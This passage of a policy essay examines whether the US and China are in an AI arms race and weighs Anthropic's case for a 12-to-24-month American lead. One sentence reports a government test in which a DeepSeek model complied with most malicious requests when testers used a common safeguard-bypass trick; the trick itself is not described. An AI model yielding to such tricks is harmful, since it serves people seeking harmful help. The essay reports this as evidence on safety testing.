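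A single remark can't show how much rhetoric affects Chinese policy. China's leaders probably pay more attention to chip controls than to newspaper advertisements, and those controls would worry them even if Americans never used the word "race". China also had its own reasons to want advanced AI long before 2025. But whether or not rhetoric is the main cause, the security dilemma only requires each government to treat the other's defensive steps as hostile, and both have begun to do that.

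The evidence fits a commercial and economic contest that both governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security. It doesn't yet show that both are racing to AGI for military power. That could change without any announcement if either government started directing its companies' computing power towards military goals.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Some people think the United States should compete harder even if no arms race exists yet. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies should aim for a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier AI by 2028. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead at the time.

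Anthropic thinks computing power makes such a lead possible. It cites an analysis predicting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese developers stay close mainly because they are talented, get around export controls and distil American models. It wants the American government to close the loopholes in the controls, stop distillation and help democracies adopt AI faster.

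Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting the lead. The first is that powerful AI could free authoritarian rulers from depending on people to carry out repression. The second is that frontier AI will shape the military balance, partly by speeding up research on other technologies that matter for security. The third is its fear that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

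The formal models partly support the worry about a close race. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader with a close rival has more reason to drop precautions, so a wider gap could let the leader be more careful. But American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have a two-year lead over China and still rush to beat one another, unless the government made them all use the time for safety.

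A planned lead could also frighten China. Anthropic says that democracies need a lead to secure "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. To a Chinese leader, this might sound like a warning that the United States intends to dictate to China once it is strong enough. In the earlier example of a declining state, a large and rapid shift in power makes an attack tempting, so a 24-month lead could be more dangerous than a lead of a few months if AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic doesn't advocate racing to a finish line and warns that the word "race" wrongly implies there is one, but this may not reassure Chinese leaders.

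Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan when only the United States had the bomb, partly because the plan would have kept it behind. It signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, when neither side could disarm the other. But a country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows the leader, if the leader offers acceptable terms.

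Business interests also influence the debate. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants to restrict their access to chips and stop them from copying its models. Either company could be right, but officials should look for evidence from people who won't profit from the policy they choose.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that American leaders can be trusted with a lead in AI. Anthropic published it less than three months after the Pentagon tried to punish the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A longer lead would weaken China's ability to impose its wishes on the United States, but it would not stop an American president from using AI against people at home.
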